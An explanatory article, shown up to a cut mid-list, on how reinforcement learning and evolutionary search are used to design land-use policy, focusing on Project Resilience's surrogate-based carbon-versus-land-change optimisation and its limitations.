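# Designing environmental and land-use policy with reinforcement learning and evolutionary search

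## How a computer searches for a land-use policy

A land-use policy is a public plan or rule for dividing a territory among forest, cropland, pasture, wetland and towns. Governments carry out such policies through zoning, protected areas, planting subsidies and limits on clearing. Planners have long used mathematics to help choose among options, and in the 2020s researchers began to apply machine learning as well. A program generates a plan, and a computer model of the land estimates its effects on carbon, cost, species or income. The program then adjusts its next plan to try to improve the score, and repeats this process many thousands of times. Most of these programs use either reinforcement learning or evolutionary search. Nearly all are research prototypes with results only from simulation.

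### Land and carbon

Plants and soils hold carbon. Clearing a forest releases much of it into the air as carbon dioxide (CO2), and a forest that grows back absorbs carbon again. Keating's *Why land-use emissions have fallen by a third this century* (2026) explains that part of the emission from deforestation is immediate, while uptake by growing trees and recovering soil is slow.

The Global Carbon Project, an international research consortium, projects that land-use change will emit 5.1 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2026, about 12% of the 43.3 billion total (*Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*). Permanent deforestation released around 3.8 billion tonnes a year over 2016–25, and new and replanted forests absorbed about half of that. Net land-use emissions averaged 4.9 billion tonnes a year over the same decade, about 21% less than in the decade before, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel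 CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). The projected rise in 2026 comes mainly from peat fires and forest degradation in south-east Asia during a strong El Niño.

Evidence from real countries shows that public policy can change these numbers. The climate scientist Pierre Friedlingstein told Keating that falling deforestation in Brazil was the main driver of the decline since the 2000s. Brazil adopted an action plan against Amazon clearing in 2004 and expanded its protected areas, and from 2006 a moratorium banned the purchase of soya grown on deforested Amazon land. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, emissions have stayed high, partly because smallholder and subsistence farming is expanding as the population grows. Land that could hold forest may already be feeding a household, and a planner who counts only carbon will miss that use.

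The carbon figure is itself uncertain. *Global Carbon Budget 2026* puts land-use emissions in 2025 at 1.2 billion tonnes of carbon, give or take 0.7 billion. (One tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of CO2; most of the systems described below count in carbon.) Scientists can measure the exchange of CO2 between land and air, but they need models to separate what people caused from what the weather caused. So a program that searches for a low-carbon land plan is trying to lower a modelled number that no instrument measures directly.

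### Situation, action, outcome

The search programs share a simple structure with three parts, which *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning with Neuroevolution* (Young, Francon and colleagues, 2023) calls context, action and outcome. In that paper's system, the context is one cell of a world map, described by its position and area, the year, and the percentage of it under forest, crops, pasture and so on. The action is a new set of percentages. There are two outcomes. The first is emissions from land-use change (ELUC), in tonnes of carbon per hectare (tC/ha), where a negative value means that the land takes up carbon. The second is the percentage of land changed, which a computer can calculate and which serves as a proxy for the disruption people would feel.

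A function maps each context to an action. Machine-learning papers call this function a "policy", but "decision rule" avoids confusion with public policy. The function is usually a neural network, a formula with hundreds or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Changing the weights changes the action it recommends for a given cell of the map.

The computer therefore often searches for the weights of a decision rule rather than for a map. Applying the finished rule to every cell produces the map, so the same rule has to work for both a rainforest margin and a wheat plain. Nobody knows the best use of each cell, so there are no correct answers to train the rule on. The researcher can only score what a rule recommends and look for a rule that scores higher.

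### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a decision rule by trial and error over a sequence of steps. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Conservation Decisions*, Lapeyrolerie, Chapman and colleagues (2021) split every application into an environment, usually a simulation, and an agent, the program that acts in it. At each step, the agent receives a description of the current state and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. This repeats until the episode ends, after which the environment resets and another episode begins.

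*RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin* (2026) describes a set-up that several studies share. A grid covers the study area, the state is the share of each land class in each cell, and an action shifts a little land from one class to another. For example, in a cell with 60% crops, 30% pasture and 10% forest, the agent might move five percentage points from crops to forest. The simulator then recalculates the total for the area, and the agent receives the gain or loss as its reward before acting again on the altered map. Each step edits a plan and need not represent a year of real time.

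At first, the actions are close to random. Over many episodes, the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that led to high reward become more likely in similar states. A common algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), keeps each change to the decision rule small, because one lucky episode could otherwise make a working rule much worse.

What the algorithm maximises is the expected sum of rewards over the whole episode, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

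J = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the second, and E is the average over possible random outcomes. Because the sum covers the whole sequence, a decision rule can learn to accept a loss now for a larger gain later, such as giving up a harvest to let a stock recover. How much later that gain can come depends on γ, so the choice of γ matters for slow processes such as forest growth. If each step is a year and γ is 0.95, a tonne of carbon absorbed thirty years from now counts as 0.21 of a tonne. If γ is 0.99, it counts as 0.74. A researcher may choose γ to make training run smoothly, but the choice also determines how much a forest's future benefits count.

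Lapeyrolerie and colleagues report that training takes thousands to millions of steps, and that good results also require careful design of the training environment and repeated tuning of the settings the researcher must choose.

### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search starts with a population of decision rules and derives better ones from them. The program tries each rule in full, gives it one overall score instead of a reward at each step, and compares it with the other rules.

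In the system that Young and colleagues built, each candidate is a small neural network whose weights, fewer than 300 of them, form one long list of numbers. One generation goes like this:

1. **Scoring.** The program applies each of the 100 candidates in the population to a large sample of map cells and averages the outcomes.
2. **Selection.** It draws a few candidates at random and makes the best of them a parent, then repeats the draw. Good candidates become parents often, and mediocre ones now and then, which keeps some variety in the population.
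3. **Crossover.** It builds a child from two parents by taking some numbers from one list and some from the other.
4. **Mutation.** It adds small random changes to a fraction of the child's numbers, so that values neither parent had can appear.

The children then compete too, and the cycle repeats, in this case for 100 generations. The procedure requires correct scores, but not an understanding of why a child does better than its parents.

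The two methods can sometimes solve the same problem. Young and colleagues remark that PPO could also have trained their decision rules. They report that earlier versions of their evolutionary method beat PPO on small test problems, including balancing a pole on a cart and the game Flappy Bird, though these two have little in common with land-use planning. RL has an advantage when each decision changes the situation for the next, because it can use the reward at every step. Evolutionary search suits problems where a rule makes one recommendation per cell and all the recommendations are scored together. It also has an advantage when there are several objectives, as the five plans below show.

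### Why both need a model of the land

Neither reinforcement learning nor evolutionary search could work on real land. At one trial per planting season, a million trials would take a million years. Most early trials are also terrible, and running them on real land could do serious damage, such as felling a forest. The program therefore tests its policies in a simulator. RL researchers call algorithms such as PPO "model-free", which can mislead here. The term means that the agent doesn't build its own model, but it still trains in a simulator that someone else built.

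Sometimes the simulator is too slow to use during the search. Young and colleagues wanted carbon estimates from BLUE, a detailed accounting model of land-use carbon. A hundred candidates over a hundred generations require roughly 10,000 scorings, each over a sample of some 390,000 historical records, or close to four billion estimates in total. They therefore ran BLUE in advance on a wide range of land-use changes and trained a neural network to approximate its estimates. A fast, learned approximation like this, used to score candidates during the search, is called a surrogate model.

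A surrogate has to be accurate for the land-use changes the search will consider, and history may contain few examples of them. Young and colleagues found that a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, was more accurate than their neural network on the worldwide test data. They rejected it because many candidate policies would convert most of a cell at once, which has rarely happened, and the random forest's estimates for changes of that size were far too small. The neural network extrapolated more sensibly, estimating larger effects for larger changes. That is a reason to prefer it, but it can at most be shown to agree with BLUE, and a search that picks the highest scores will also tend to pick candidates whose scores are too high because of surrogate error.

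### Linear programming and exact methods

Researchers were using computers to allocate land well before they tried these methods. *Computational Intelligence based Land-use Allocation Approaches for Mixed Use Areas* (2025) traces the theory of farmland allocation back to 1826, and the later work it lists includes a study that used linear programming to balance conflicting goals across 147 regions of Du Page County.

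Linear programming finds the best plan when the objective and all the limits are sums of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. Say a district has 100 hectares of cropland, each hectare converted to forest takes up 50 tonnes of carbon, and at least 70 hectares must stay as crops. The plan that takes up the most carbon converts 30 hectares, for a total of 1,500 tonnes. A solver can do the same for thousands of land parcels and dozens of limits, and can prove that no permitted plan does better. It also calculates how much relaxing each limit would improve the result. In this district, lowering the crop requirement by one hectare would add 50 tonnes. RL and evolutionary search return the best plan they found, without proof that it is the best possible.

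The drawback of linear programming is that it assumes each hectare changed has a fixed effect. A patch of habitat may be worth little alone but a lot when it joins two others, so no fixed value per hectare is right. Young and colleagues criticize an earlier plan for the city of Nanjing for this reason, since it used linear programming and could not exploit nonlinear effects. Their own data weaken the criticism somewhat, because across the globe a straight line between the amount of land changed and the size of the carbon effect accounted for 92% of the variation. If carbon is all that matters, a linear program may do nearly as well as a neural network, and anyone proposing a neural network should have to show what it adds.

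Decisions over time are harder for exact methods. The classical technique, dynamic programming, works out the best action for every possible state, and the number of states grows very quickly. A map of 100 cells with five possible uses per cell has about 10⁷⁰ versions. Lapeyrolerie and colleagues note that conventional methods cannot solve problems with so many states or actions, whereas RL with neural networks has done well on some problems of that size.

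### Five plans and one score

All these methods need a definition of "best", which isn't obvious when there is more than one objective. Suppose a planner has five options for a region. The numbers are invented. The last three columns give a score, which is the carbon removed minus a weight times the percentage of land changed.

| Plan | Carbon removed (tC/ha) | Land changed | Score at weight 0.9 | Score at weight 0.5 | Score at weight 0.05 |
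|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10% | **1** | 5 | 9.5 |
| B | 18 | 20% | 0 | **8** | 17 |
| C | 20 | 40% | −16 | 0 | **18** |
| D | 9 | 25% | – | – | – |
| E | 11 | 14% | −1.6 | 4 | 10.3 |

Plan A removes more carbon than plan D and changes less land, so nobody who cares about these two objectives would choose D. This means that A dominates D. None of the remaining four plans dominates another, because removing more carbon requires changing more land. These four plans, A, E, B and C, form the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option can beat on one objective without doing worse on another.

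To pick one of the four plans, the planner needs a further judgement, usually expressed as the weight in a weighted sum like the one in the table. The weight is the number of tonnes per hectare that the planner would give up to leave one more percent of the land alone. Plan A scores highest at any weight above 0.8, plan B between 0.1 and 0.8, and plan C below 0.1. Moving the weight from 0.79 to 0.81 therefore halves the amount of land that the plan disturbs, yet a planner is unlikely to have a firm view on which of those two weights is right.

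No weight gives plan E the best score, because E beats A only when the weight is below 0.25 and beats B only when it is above about 1.17. Yet E is on the Pareto front, and a planner might well want it. On a chart with land changed along the bottom and carbon up the side, the straight line from A to B is at 13.2 tC/ha at 14% change, and E lies below it at 11. A weighted sum can only find plans on the outer edge of the front, so it misses E, which sits in a dent. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) sets out this textbook result and adds that where the front curves inwards all the way, weighted sums find only the extreme plans at its two ends.

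Dents matter only when plans cannot be blended. If the planner could apply plan A to 60% of the region and plan B to the other 40%, the mixture would change 14% of the land and remove 13.2 tC/ha, which is better than E on both measures. Where plans blend freely like this, the weighted sum loses very little. But some plans do not blend. For example, half a wildlife corridor connects nothing, and a wetland that needs a certain water level gets no benefit from half that level.

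Other scores can select a plan that lies in a dent. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes the Chebyshev score, which measures how far a plan falls short of an ideal on each objective and judges the plan by its worst shortfall. If the ideal is the best value in each column, 20 tC/ha and 10% change, and one tonne counts the same as one percentage point, then the worst shortfall is 10 for plan A (on carbon), 10 for B and 30 for C (both on land), and 9 for E, so E scores best.

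How objectives are combined matters especially in RL, which needs one number at every step. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports that most RL methods that combine several objectives into one still use a weighted sum because it is simple. In its own tests on strongly dented fronts, a smoothed version of the Chebyshev score worked better. That version needs an ideal point, which is unknown at the start of training, so the program has to estimate it along the way. The alternatives are not reliable either; *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses several non-linear scores for PPO that should reach the dents in theory, but lists them under a heading that includes the phrase "empirical failure modes".

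Evolutionary search can avoid the single number because it has a whole population of candidates, which it can rank by dominance. NSGA-II, the selection method that Young and colleagues used, puts every undominated candidate in the top rank, then sets those aside and finds the next rank among the rest. Here A, B, C and E would share the top rank and D would be in the second. Within a rank, the method favours candidates with few near neighbours, to spread the population along the front. The planner then has to choose from the whole front, including E.

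### Limits that nothing can buy off

A constraint is a limit that a plan may not break, however well it scores otherwise. If the planner tells the program to remove as much carbon as possible while changing no more than 15% of the land, plans B and C are ruled out. Plan E then beats plan A on carbon removed, by 11 to 10, even though no weight could have selected E.

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another. Suppose that plan B would drain a rare wetland that A and E leave alone. At weight 0.5, B leads A by 8 to 5, so if the planner adds a penalty smaller than 3 for draining the wetland, B still scores higher. Economists who accept such exchanges in principle hold a view known as weak sustainability. Under the opposing view, strong sustainability, a gain on one environmental or social measure should not be allowed to offset a loss on another, because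 nothing, including extra carbon storage, can replace a drained wetland or an extinct species. A planner who holds this view would make protecting the wetland a constraint, which would rule out B however much carbon it stored.

Constraints also have drawbacks. A 15% limit on change rules out a plan with 15.1% change, even if that plan would double the carbon. Adding constraints may also leave a planner with no options. For example, none of the five plans provides at least 12 tC/ha with at most 15% change. A weighted sum always returns an answer, which is a large part of its appeal to people who need one. Choosing a limit is no more scientific than choosing a weight, though the choice is much easier to explain at a public meeting.

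Real systems mix the two. Young and colleagues bar their program from changing primary vegetation, land that people have never cleared or logged, because they judge that replanting cannot bring it back. The rule holds however much carbon a change would store, so the system treats this land as strong sustainability would require. Cropland has no such protection. In the basic version the program can freely turn fields into forest, and in an extended version minimizing crop loss becomes a third objective, which the program trades off against the others along the Pareto front. A minimum food supply applies only if a person reviews the plans on the front and rejects every one that falls below it.

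## Project Resilience: trading carbon against the amount of land changed

Young and colleagues' system is the first application of Project Resilience, a volunteer project that began in 2022 under the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Most of the researchers work at Cognizant AI Labs, part of the IT company Cognizant, or at the University of Texas at Austin. According to the Project Resilience website, the goal is a trade-off between carbon emissions and the cost of changing land use. The ITU lists a public demonstration at a workshop of its AI for Good summit in July 2023. The team reports no government using the system to plan land use, and all the results below come from simulation.

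The researchers had earlier used the same approach to search for COVID-19 restrictions. Iceland's government asked them in 2021 for advice on opening schools, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *With Evolutionary AI, Scientists Find Hidden Keys for Better Land Use*. In *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise*, Meyerson, Francon and colleagues (2024) further evolved 169 decision rules that competitors had submitted to a pandemic-response contest, scoring the results with a predictive model rather than in the real world.

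### The method, and the steps missing here

The method is called Evolutionary Surrogate-assisted Prescription (ESP). As Francon, Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Effective Reinforcement Learning through Evolutionary Surrogate-Assisted Prescription*, describe it, the full procedure is a loop:

1. Train a surrogate model on records of past decisions and their outcomes.
2. Evolve decision rules, using the surrogate to score them.
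3. Apply the best rule in the real world.
4. Add the new outcomes to the records.
5. Go back to step 1, until the results stop improving.

Steps 3 and 4 correct the surrogate. If it overestimates the benefit of an action, the search will favour that action, the real trial will turn out worse than predicted, and the next surrogate will be trained on that result. Francon and colleagues show this on a toy problem where the situation and the action are each a single number. Starting from ten random trials, ESP settled near the best rule within 125 real trials, while PPO was still far from it after 1,000.

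The land-use study describes only steps 1 and 2. Young and colleagues understandably did not try the recommended changes on real land, so the surrogate was never corrected using their results. They cite ESP's success on test problems as a reason to expect good results for land use. Those tests regularly ran the best rules in the actual task, so their success is weaker evidence for a version of the method without real trials.

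### From land records to tonnes of carbon

The land data come from Land-Use Harmonization 2 (LUH2), a reconstruction of how people have used land in each year since 850, with projections to 2100. LUH2 divides the world into cells of 0.25 by 0.25 degrees. Near the equator, a cell is about 28 km across and covers roughly 77,000 hectares. Young and colleagues use the percentage of each cell in eight categories:

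- primary forest and other primary vegetation, which people have never cleared or logged
- secondary forest and other secondary vegetation, which is recovering from logging or from farming
- cropland, with all crops pooled
- managed pasture
- range, which is natural grassland, savannah and similar land where animals graze
- urban land

The carbon figures come from BLUE (Bookkeeping of Land-Use Emissions), a bookkeeping model. It gives each kind of vegetation a carbon density (the tonnes of carbon that a hectare holds in plants and soil) and a curve for how quickly carbon leaves or returns after a change. It uses these to track the carbon gained or lost when land moves from one category to another. Because it counts only human changes, it separates their effect from that of the weather. BLUE is one of four such models used for the land-use estimates in the annual Global Carbon Budget.

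For this study, BLUE supplied committed emissions, a different quantity from the one in the Global Carbon Budget. According to the notes to Project Resilience's public dataset, this figure is the total carbon released or absorbed in the year of a land-use change and all later years, assigned to the year of the change. If a new forest absorbs 2 tonnes of carbon per hectare each year for 40 years, the committed figure is −80 tC/ha in the year of planting, although after ten years the trees have absorbed only 20 tonnes per hectare.

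This is the same as setting the discount factor γ to 1, so a tonne absorbed in 2065 counts as much as a tonne absorbed now. That is defensible for a long-run question, but a government with a target for 2035 needs yearly figures, which the system does not produce. The choice also treats clearing and planting as if they were equally fast. One of the journal's reviewers objected in a public report that a felled forest can release its carbon quickly, while a new one takes far longer to store it. The published paper acknowledges that it leaves out the timing. The system also credits the full 80 tonnes whether or not the forest survives the 40 years, which is the problem of permanence.

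The resulting dataset has 41.4 million rows, each giving a cell's land use in one year, the change to the next year, and BLUE's estimate of the committed emissions. Cognizant's *Discovering smarter land-use strategies with AI* (2025) describes the estimates as covering "hypothetical transitions", whereas Project Resilience's notes describe year-to-year changes in the LUH2 reconstruction. A cell seldom changes much in a single year, so if the rows are historical, the surrogate had few examples of the large changes that the search would later propose.

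### Three candidate surrogates

Young and colleagues trained three surrogates on years up to 2011 and compared the average size of their errors on 2012–2021, measured against BLUE's figures in tC/ha. The linear model used only the change in each land category, while the random forest and the neural network also used the cell's location, area, year and existing land use.

| Surrogate (trained on global data) | Whole world | Western Europe | South America | United States |
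|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.074 | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.035 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.076 | 0.028 |
| Neural network | 0.050 | 0.046 | 0.110 | 0.025 |

The random forest had the lowest error worldwide in the later version of the study, which used thirty years of training data. The first version, *Discovering Effective Policies for Land-Use Planning* (Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues, 2023), trained the global random forest on only two years of data and reported an error of 0.056 for it and 0.053 for the neural network.

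The team still chose the neural network because the random forest's estimates for large changes were far too small. A decision tree sorts a new case into a group of similar training records and returns the group's average outcome. A random forest averages many such trees, so it can never return a value more extreme than those in its training data. An evolutionary search that relied on one would have avoided large changes because of these underestimates. The neural network doesn't have this limit. It also takes up 363 kilobytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the random forest.

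This is a sensible argument for rejecting the random forest, but it doesn't show that the neural network predicts large changes accurately. The error of 0.050 tC/ha comes from changes that occurred between one year and the next. The evolved plans discussed below average −18 tC/ha, which is 360 times the size of that error. We can therefore infer very little from the published error about how wrong the surrogate might be on those plans.

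All three surrogates generally agreed on whether a conversion releases or absorbs carbon. They also agreed on the ranking of land uses (forest is best, then pasture, then crops), and BLUE gives broadly the same ranking. Young and colleagues take this as a sign that the results are reliable. The reviewer replied that all three could agree and still be wrong. This is a fair objection, since all three learned from the same BLUE estimates and would share any error in them. Agreement on the ranking also doesn't show that the estimated sizes of the carbon changes are right, and the search uses those sizes to decide which cells to change.

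A second check found errors. The surrogate has no direct information about climate, so the team tested whether latitude and longitude could stand in for it. They used the surrogate to estimate the emissions from turning every cell entirely into cropland. Cropland holds little carbon, so the estimates should roughly match the amount of carbon the land holds now. The broad pattern was right, with high values in the Amazon and the Congo Basin and low ones in Central Asia. But the estimates were too high in Australia's Great Victoria Desert, northeastern Siberia and northern Africa. LUH2 classifies these places almost entirely as non-forest primary vegetation, and the neural network wrongly predicted that clearing it would release a lot of carbon. This is partly because LUH2 spreads national statistics evenly where it lacks local data.

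These errors should do little harm, because the system is not allowed to change primary land, but they show that a surrogate with a low average error can still be badly wrong about whole regions. South America is a more practical concern, because the neural network's error there is more than twice its worldwide error and the evolved plans include large changes in the Pampas, the farming plains in the south of the continent.

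### What the decision rule may change

The decision rule takes 12 numbers as input: the cell's eight land-use percentages, its latitude, longitude and area, and the year. It returns new shares for five land uses: secondary forest, other secondary vegetation, cropland, pasture and range. The program scales these shares so that they cover the same amount of land as before. For example, if a cell has 20% primary forest, 50% crops and 30% pasture, the rule can redistribute only the 80% that is crops and pasture. The new shares might be 30% crops, 25% pasture and 25% secondary forest. The program adds up the increases to get the amount of land changed, which is 25% here.

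Primary vegetation stays fixed because replanting cannot restore it. Young and colleagues add that BLUE assigns a lower carbon content to the vegetation that regrows. Urban land also stays fixed, because other authorities plan it.

Because the system bans changes to primary land and scores only changes from the current map, no plan can earn credit for saving a primary forest that someone would otherwise have cleared. The paper does not discuss this limitation. Falling deforestation in Brazil was the main driver of the decline in land-use emissions since the 2000s, so the system cannot recommend preventing deforestation, the kind of policy with the best record. It is mostly limited to recommending that farmland be turned into forest.

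As described earlier, the search evolved a population of 100 decision rules over 100 generations, using NSGA-II to rank them by average ELUC and average percentage of land changed. At the end, the program gathered the undominated rules from all generations into one Pareto front, from which a planner can choose a rule.

### The search needed a head start

Evolutionary search usually begins with random networks, but Young and colleagues added two hand-designed rules. One leaves land use unchanged, and the other turns as much land as possible into secondary forest. The team called this an application of RHEA (Realizing Human Expertise through AI), a framework from Meyerson and colleagues with four steps: define the problem, gather solutions from experts, train a neural network to imitate each solution, and evolve the resulting networks together. The third step is necessary because evolution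 can only combine solutions of the same form.

Without the two seeds, ten runs of the search combined did not find the half of the Pareto front where plans change little land. When the seeds were included, 94% of the final rules had the no-change rule among their ancestors, and 87% had the all-forest rule. Adding 19 more seeds, which imitated a simple rule at different levels of change, brought no significant improvement.

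The paper presents this as evidence for the value of human expertise. That seems generous, because "do nothing" and "plant trees everywhere" take no expertise to think of. The network's design is a likelier explanation. To leave a cell alone, the network has to reproduce five of its inputs almost exactly in its outputs, and random weights are very unlikely to do that. If the network instead returned the change in each category, with zero as the natural starting point, the search might not have needed the seeded plans. The experiment is still useful to anyone building such a system, because a planner who saw only the unseeded results might have concluded that low-disruption plans were not available, when the search had failed to find them.

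### How much better than a simple rule?

Young and colleagues compared the evolved rules with two simple ones. Both convert land to secondary forest until they reach a limit on the percentage of each cell that may change. The Even Heuristic takes the same proportion from every available land-use category. The Perfect Heuristic starts with the category that the linear model predicts will save the most carbon, and moves to the next when that category runs out. The name is somewhat misleading, because the rule is perfect only if the linear model is correct and every cell has the same limit.

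Project Resilience compares whole Pareto fronts by their hypervolume, which is the share of a rectangle that the plans on a front dominate. One side of the rectangle is land changed, from 0 to 100%, and the other is carbon saved, from zero to the largest saving considered, for example 50 tC/ha. A plan that changes 20% of the land and saves 25 tC/ha dominates every point with more change and less carbon saved. That area is 80% of the width times 50% of the height, or 0.40 of the rectangle. A second plan with 60% change and 40 tC/ha saved adds another 40% times 30%, or 0.12, for a total hypervolume of 0.52. A higher hypervolume is better because the front leaves less room for improvement.

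The evolved rules reached 0.616, about 9% higher than the Perfect Heuristic at 0.566, and the Even Heuristic reached 0.512. However, this comparison covers the whole range of land change, including plans that would change 80% of the world's available land. At that end, all three methods converge because nearly everything becomes forest and there is little left to decide.

The evolved rules did best in the middle of the range. In a matched comparison near 20% land change, the evolved rule averaged −18 tC/ha, the Perfect Heuristic −14 and the Even Heuristic −12. For small changes, the heuristics were slightly better, perhaps because the surrogate cannot tell small changes apart. The paper calls the middle range the most useful, but in discussing the half of the front missing from the experiment without seeds, it describes plans with small changes as the most realistic for decision-makers. If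 that is right, the heuristics do slightly better in the range where a government would be most likely to use the system.

### Winning on average, and in one cell out of 24,204

In the matched comparison, the evolved rule changed slightly less land on average than the Perfect Heuristic and saved more carbon. Yet it dominated the heuristic in only one of the 24,204 test samples, each a cell in a particular year. In all the others, it either changed more land or saved less carbon.

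For example, suppose two cells are the same size, and cell X saves 1 tC/ha for each percentage point of land changed, while cell Y saves 0.2 tC/ha. The three plans below each change 20% of the land on average.

| Plan | Saved in X (tC/ha) | Saved in Y (tC/ha) | Average saved (tC/ha) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change 20% of X and 20% of Y | 20 | 4 | 12 |
| Change 40% of X and none of Y | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Change 30% of X and 10% of Y | 30 | 2 | 16 |

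The plan that concentrates everything in X averages 20 tC/ha, compared with 12 for the even plan, so it dominates on average but not in either cell. In X it saves more carbon but changes more land, and in Y it saves less carbon but changes less land. The evolved rule also makes large changes in the cells where they save the most carbon. A rule that moves change from one place to another will hardly ever be better on both measures in the same place, so the count of 1 in 24,204 is not a sign of failure.

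The heuristics could not use this strategy because both had to apply one limit to every cell, set at 35% to reach an average of about 20%. The evolved rule had no limit for individual cells. In the two-cell example, concentrating the change raises the average from 12 to 20 even though each cell saves a fixed amount per point. This gain does not depend on the nonlinear relationships that Young and colleagues conclude the evolved rules are probably exploiting.

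A fairer comparison would let a simple rule choose among cells too. The rule could rank all land by carbon saved per hectare changed and convert it in that order until the average change reached 20%. With the linear model's values, it would probably convert all cropland before any rangeland. The evolved rule differs from the heuristics mainly in a similar way, changing more cropland and almost no rangeland. The neural network might still improve on this simple rule, because it can distinguish a wet region from a dry one. Without this baseline, we can't tell how much of the improvement from −14 to −18 needed a neural network or evolution.

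### Where the change would fall

In the example, the residents of X give up 40% of their land and the residents of Y give up nothing, but the average of 20% doesn't show this. The third plan in the table limits the change in any cell to 30%, which spreads the burden a little but makes the carbon result 4 tC/ha worse than the concentrated plan's. A planner might accept that trade-off, but the system never presents it because neither of its two objectives measures how evenly the change is spread. The limit that restricts the heuristics also happens to prevent any place from losing more than 35% of its land.

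The evolved rule recommends the largest changes in the US Midwest, around the Gulf of Guinea, in South and Southeast Asia, in continental Europe and in the Pampas. It recommends little change in dry areas such as the Sahara, the Middle East, Central Asia, the US Southwest and northwestern Australia. Young and colleagues observe that the rule recommends more change where more crops can grow. Fertile, well-watered land can support a dense forest, so foresting it saves the most carbon per hectare, but it is also good farmland, and many people already make a living from it.

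Replacing cropland with forest does much more good than replacing rangeland, a finding that the University of Texas at Austin presents as a surprise. The linear model already gave priority to cropland, as did the Perfect Heuristic, which follows the linear model's ranking. The finding therefore comes from BLUE's carbon figures rather than the evolutionary search. The university and the researchers use the slogan "Pick your battles" for the strategy. This is good advice for saving carbon, but it spares other places by putting the burden of change on farmers in the chosen regions.

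### Adding cropland as a third objective

The reviewer thought it unrealistic to let the search reduce food production without limit. The published paper includes an experiment in which the search also minimises the change in cropland. For this experiment, Young and colleagues added a third seed, a rule that turns as much land as possible into forest without changing any cropland, and compared the results with a "No Crop" version of the Perfect Heuristic.

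The No Crop heuristic did quite poorly on carbon and on total land changed. The evolved rules covered a range of compromises, and in general those that spared more cropland did worse on the other two objectives. Some of them beat the Perfect Heuristic on all three objectives. One of these, for example, removed slightly less cropland and made up for it by removing more pasture.

Cognizant makes a bolder claim about this result than the paper does, writing that the system shifted land "from pasture and other less essential areas" rather than converting crops. The paper's rule still converts a lot of cropland, only slightly less than the heuristic does. The model also does not measure how essential pasture is. Pasture produces food, and a family that lives from cattle would not call it less essential.

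Cropland area is also a rough proxy for food. The dataset pools all crops, so a hectare of irrigated rice counts the same as a hectare of low-yield millet. The paper assumes that current cropland is sufficient and says that a planner could set a different level. A limit on lost calories or protein would be closer to what the reviewer wanted, but it would need yield data, which the system lacks. Even then, a country could meet its limit by importing food grown on newly cleared land abroad, a form of leakage that the model does not track.

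### Only the surrogate scored the plans

All of the carbon results above, from the hypervolumes to the −18 tC/ha, are estimates from the neural surrogate. Young and colleagues used it both to select the rules during the search and to score them in the final comparison. The cells in that comparison came from 2012–2021 and were not used in the search. This tests whether a rule still works on new maps, but not whether the surrogate's carbon estimates are right. The paper does not report running any evolved plan through BLUE.

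This favours the evolved rules. Evolution selected them from thousands of candidates using the surrogate's estimates, so some of their advantage may come from the surrogate's errors, a problem known as the optimiser's curse. The heuristics were not selected this way. The Perfect Heuristic got its order of priorities from the linear model, and the Even Heuristic used no carbon model to decide which land to convert.

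Running the evolved rule's and the Perfect Heuristic's plans through BLUE for the 24,204 samples in the matched comparison would show whether the gap of 4 tC/ha also appears in BLUE's own estimates. BLUE was too slow to score every candidate during the search, but this check would be far less work, and BLUE had already produced the 41.4 million estimates that the team used to train and test the surrogates. Finding out whether BLUE is right about actual forests and soils would require comparing its figures with field measurements.

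### Land changed is not economic disruption

The University of Texas at Austin announced that the tool balances carbon storage against "minimizing economic disruptions". In the paper, the second objective is the percentage of land changed. The model contains no prices, wages, yields or land values. As an invented example, suppose that a hectare of maize earns its owner $1,000 a year and a hectare of rough grazing earns $50. The model counts converting either one as the same amount of disruption. Since converting cropland usually saves more carbon, the search will tend to choose the maize field, even though its owner loses twenty times as much income. The percentage of land changed is therefore least reliable as a measure of economic disruption in the places where the system recommends the most change.

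In the interactive tool that Young and colleagues describe, the user selects a cell on a map and one of the evolved rules, and the tool displays the recommended land shares with their estimated carbon effect. The user can then move sliders to try other shares. In the paper's example, changing 29% of the land in a United Kingdom cell saves 26 tC/ha, with less cropland and pasture and more secondary forest and range. The announcement says that legislators can use the tool to find out how tax credits and similar incentives would affect land use and carbon, but the tool in the paper does not do this.

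A tax credit would affect carbon by changing how landowners use their land. To estimate its effect, a model would need to predict how many landowners would accept a given payment, which ones, and what they would do with the land. The paper doesn't model landowners. It takes the new land use as given and estimates the resulting carbon. A legislator who already knew that a credit would turn 10% of a county's cropland into forest could enter that figure, but predicting it is the hard part of estimating the credit's effect.

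The system also does not measure habitats or species. Daniel Young told the university that planting forests everywhere would destroy rare habitats and the food supply, so planners need to find a balance. Protecting primary vegetation saves some habitats, but the system may still convert savannah or recovering grassland to forest. The evolved rule mostly leaves rangeland alone because trees there would save little carbon, so a different carbon estimate could change that.

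### The authors' caveats and plans

Miikkulainen and colleagues called the first version a "practical tool" for decision-makers. The reviewer of the journal version called it "at-best a prototype" and warned that people could misunderstand it and make disastrous planning decisions. The reviewer thought LUH2 was too simplified to serve as a baseline for local policy, because its purpose is to reconstruct land use over many centuries. The reviewer accepted the paper after revisions, and in the published version Miikkulainen and colleagues call the system a proof of concept. Cognizant used the same term in an article about three months later and admitted "simplified assumptions", but also described the system as a "potential game-changer".

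Young and colleagues acknowledge most of the limits. The grid is coarse for local recommendations, and differences between crops matter locally. The carbon densities reflect the recent past and leave out fire, drought and the effects of a warmer climate and higher CO2 levels. The model also assumes that each land-use change happens completely and at once.

For most of these they propose a remedy:

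- **Finer data.** More detailed maps and separate crop types would allow more specific recommendations.
- **Several surrogates together.** Models that the team trained on one region often do better there than the global model, so combining them may reduce the error.
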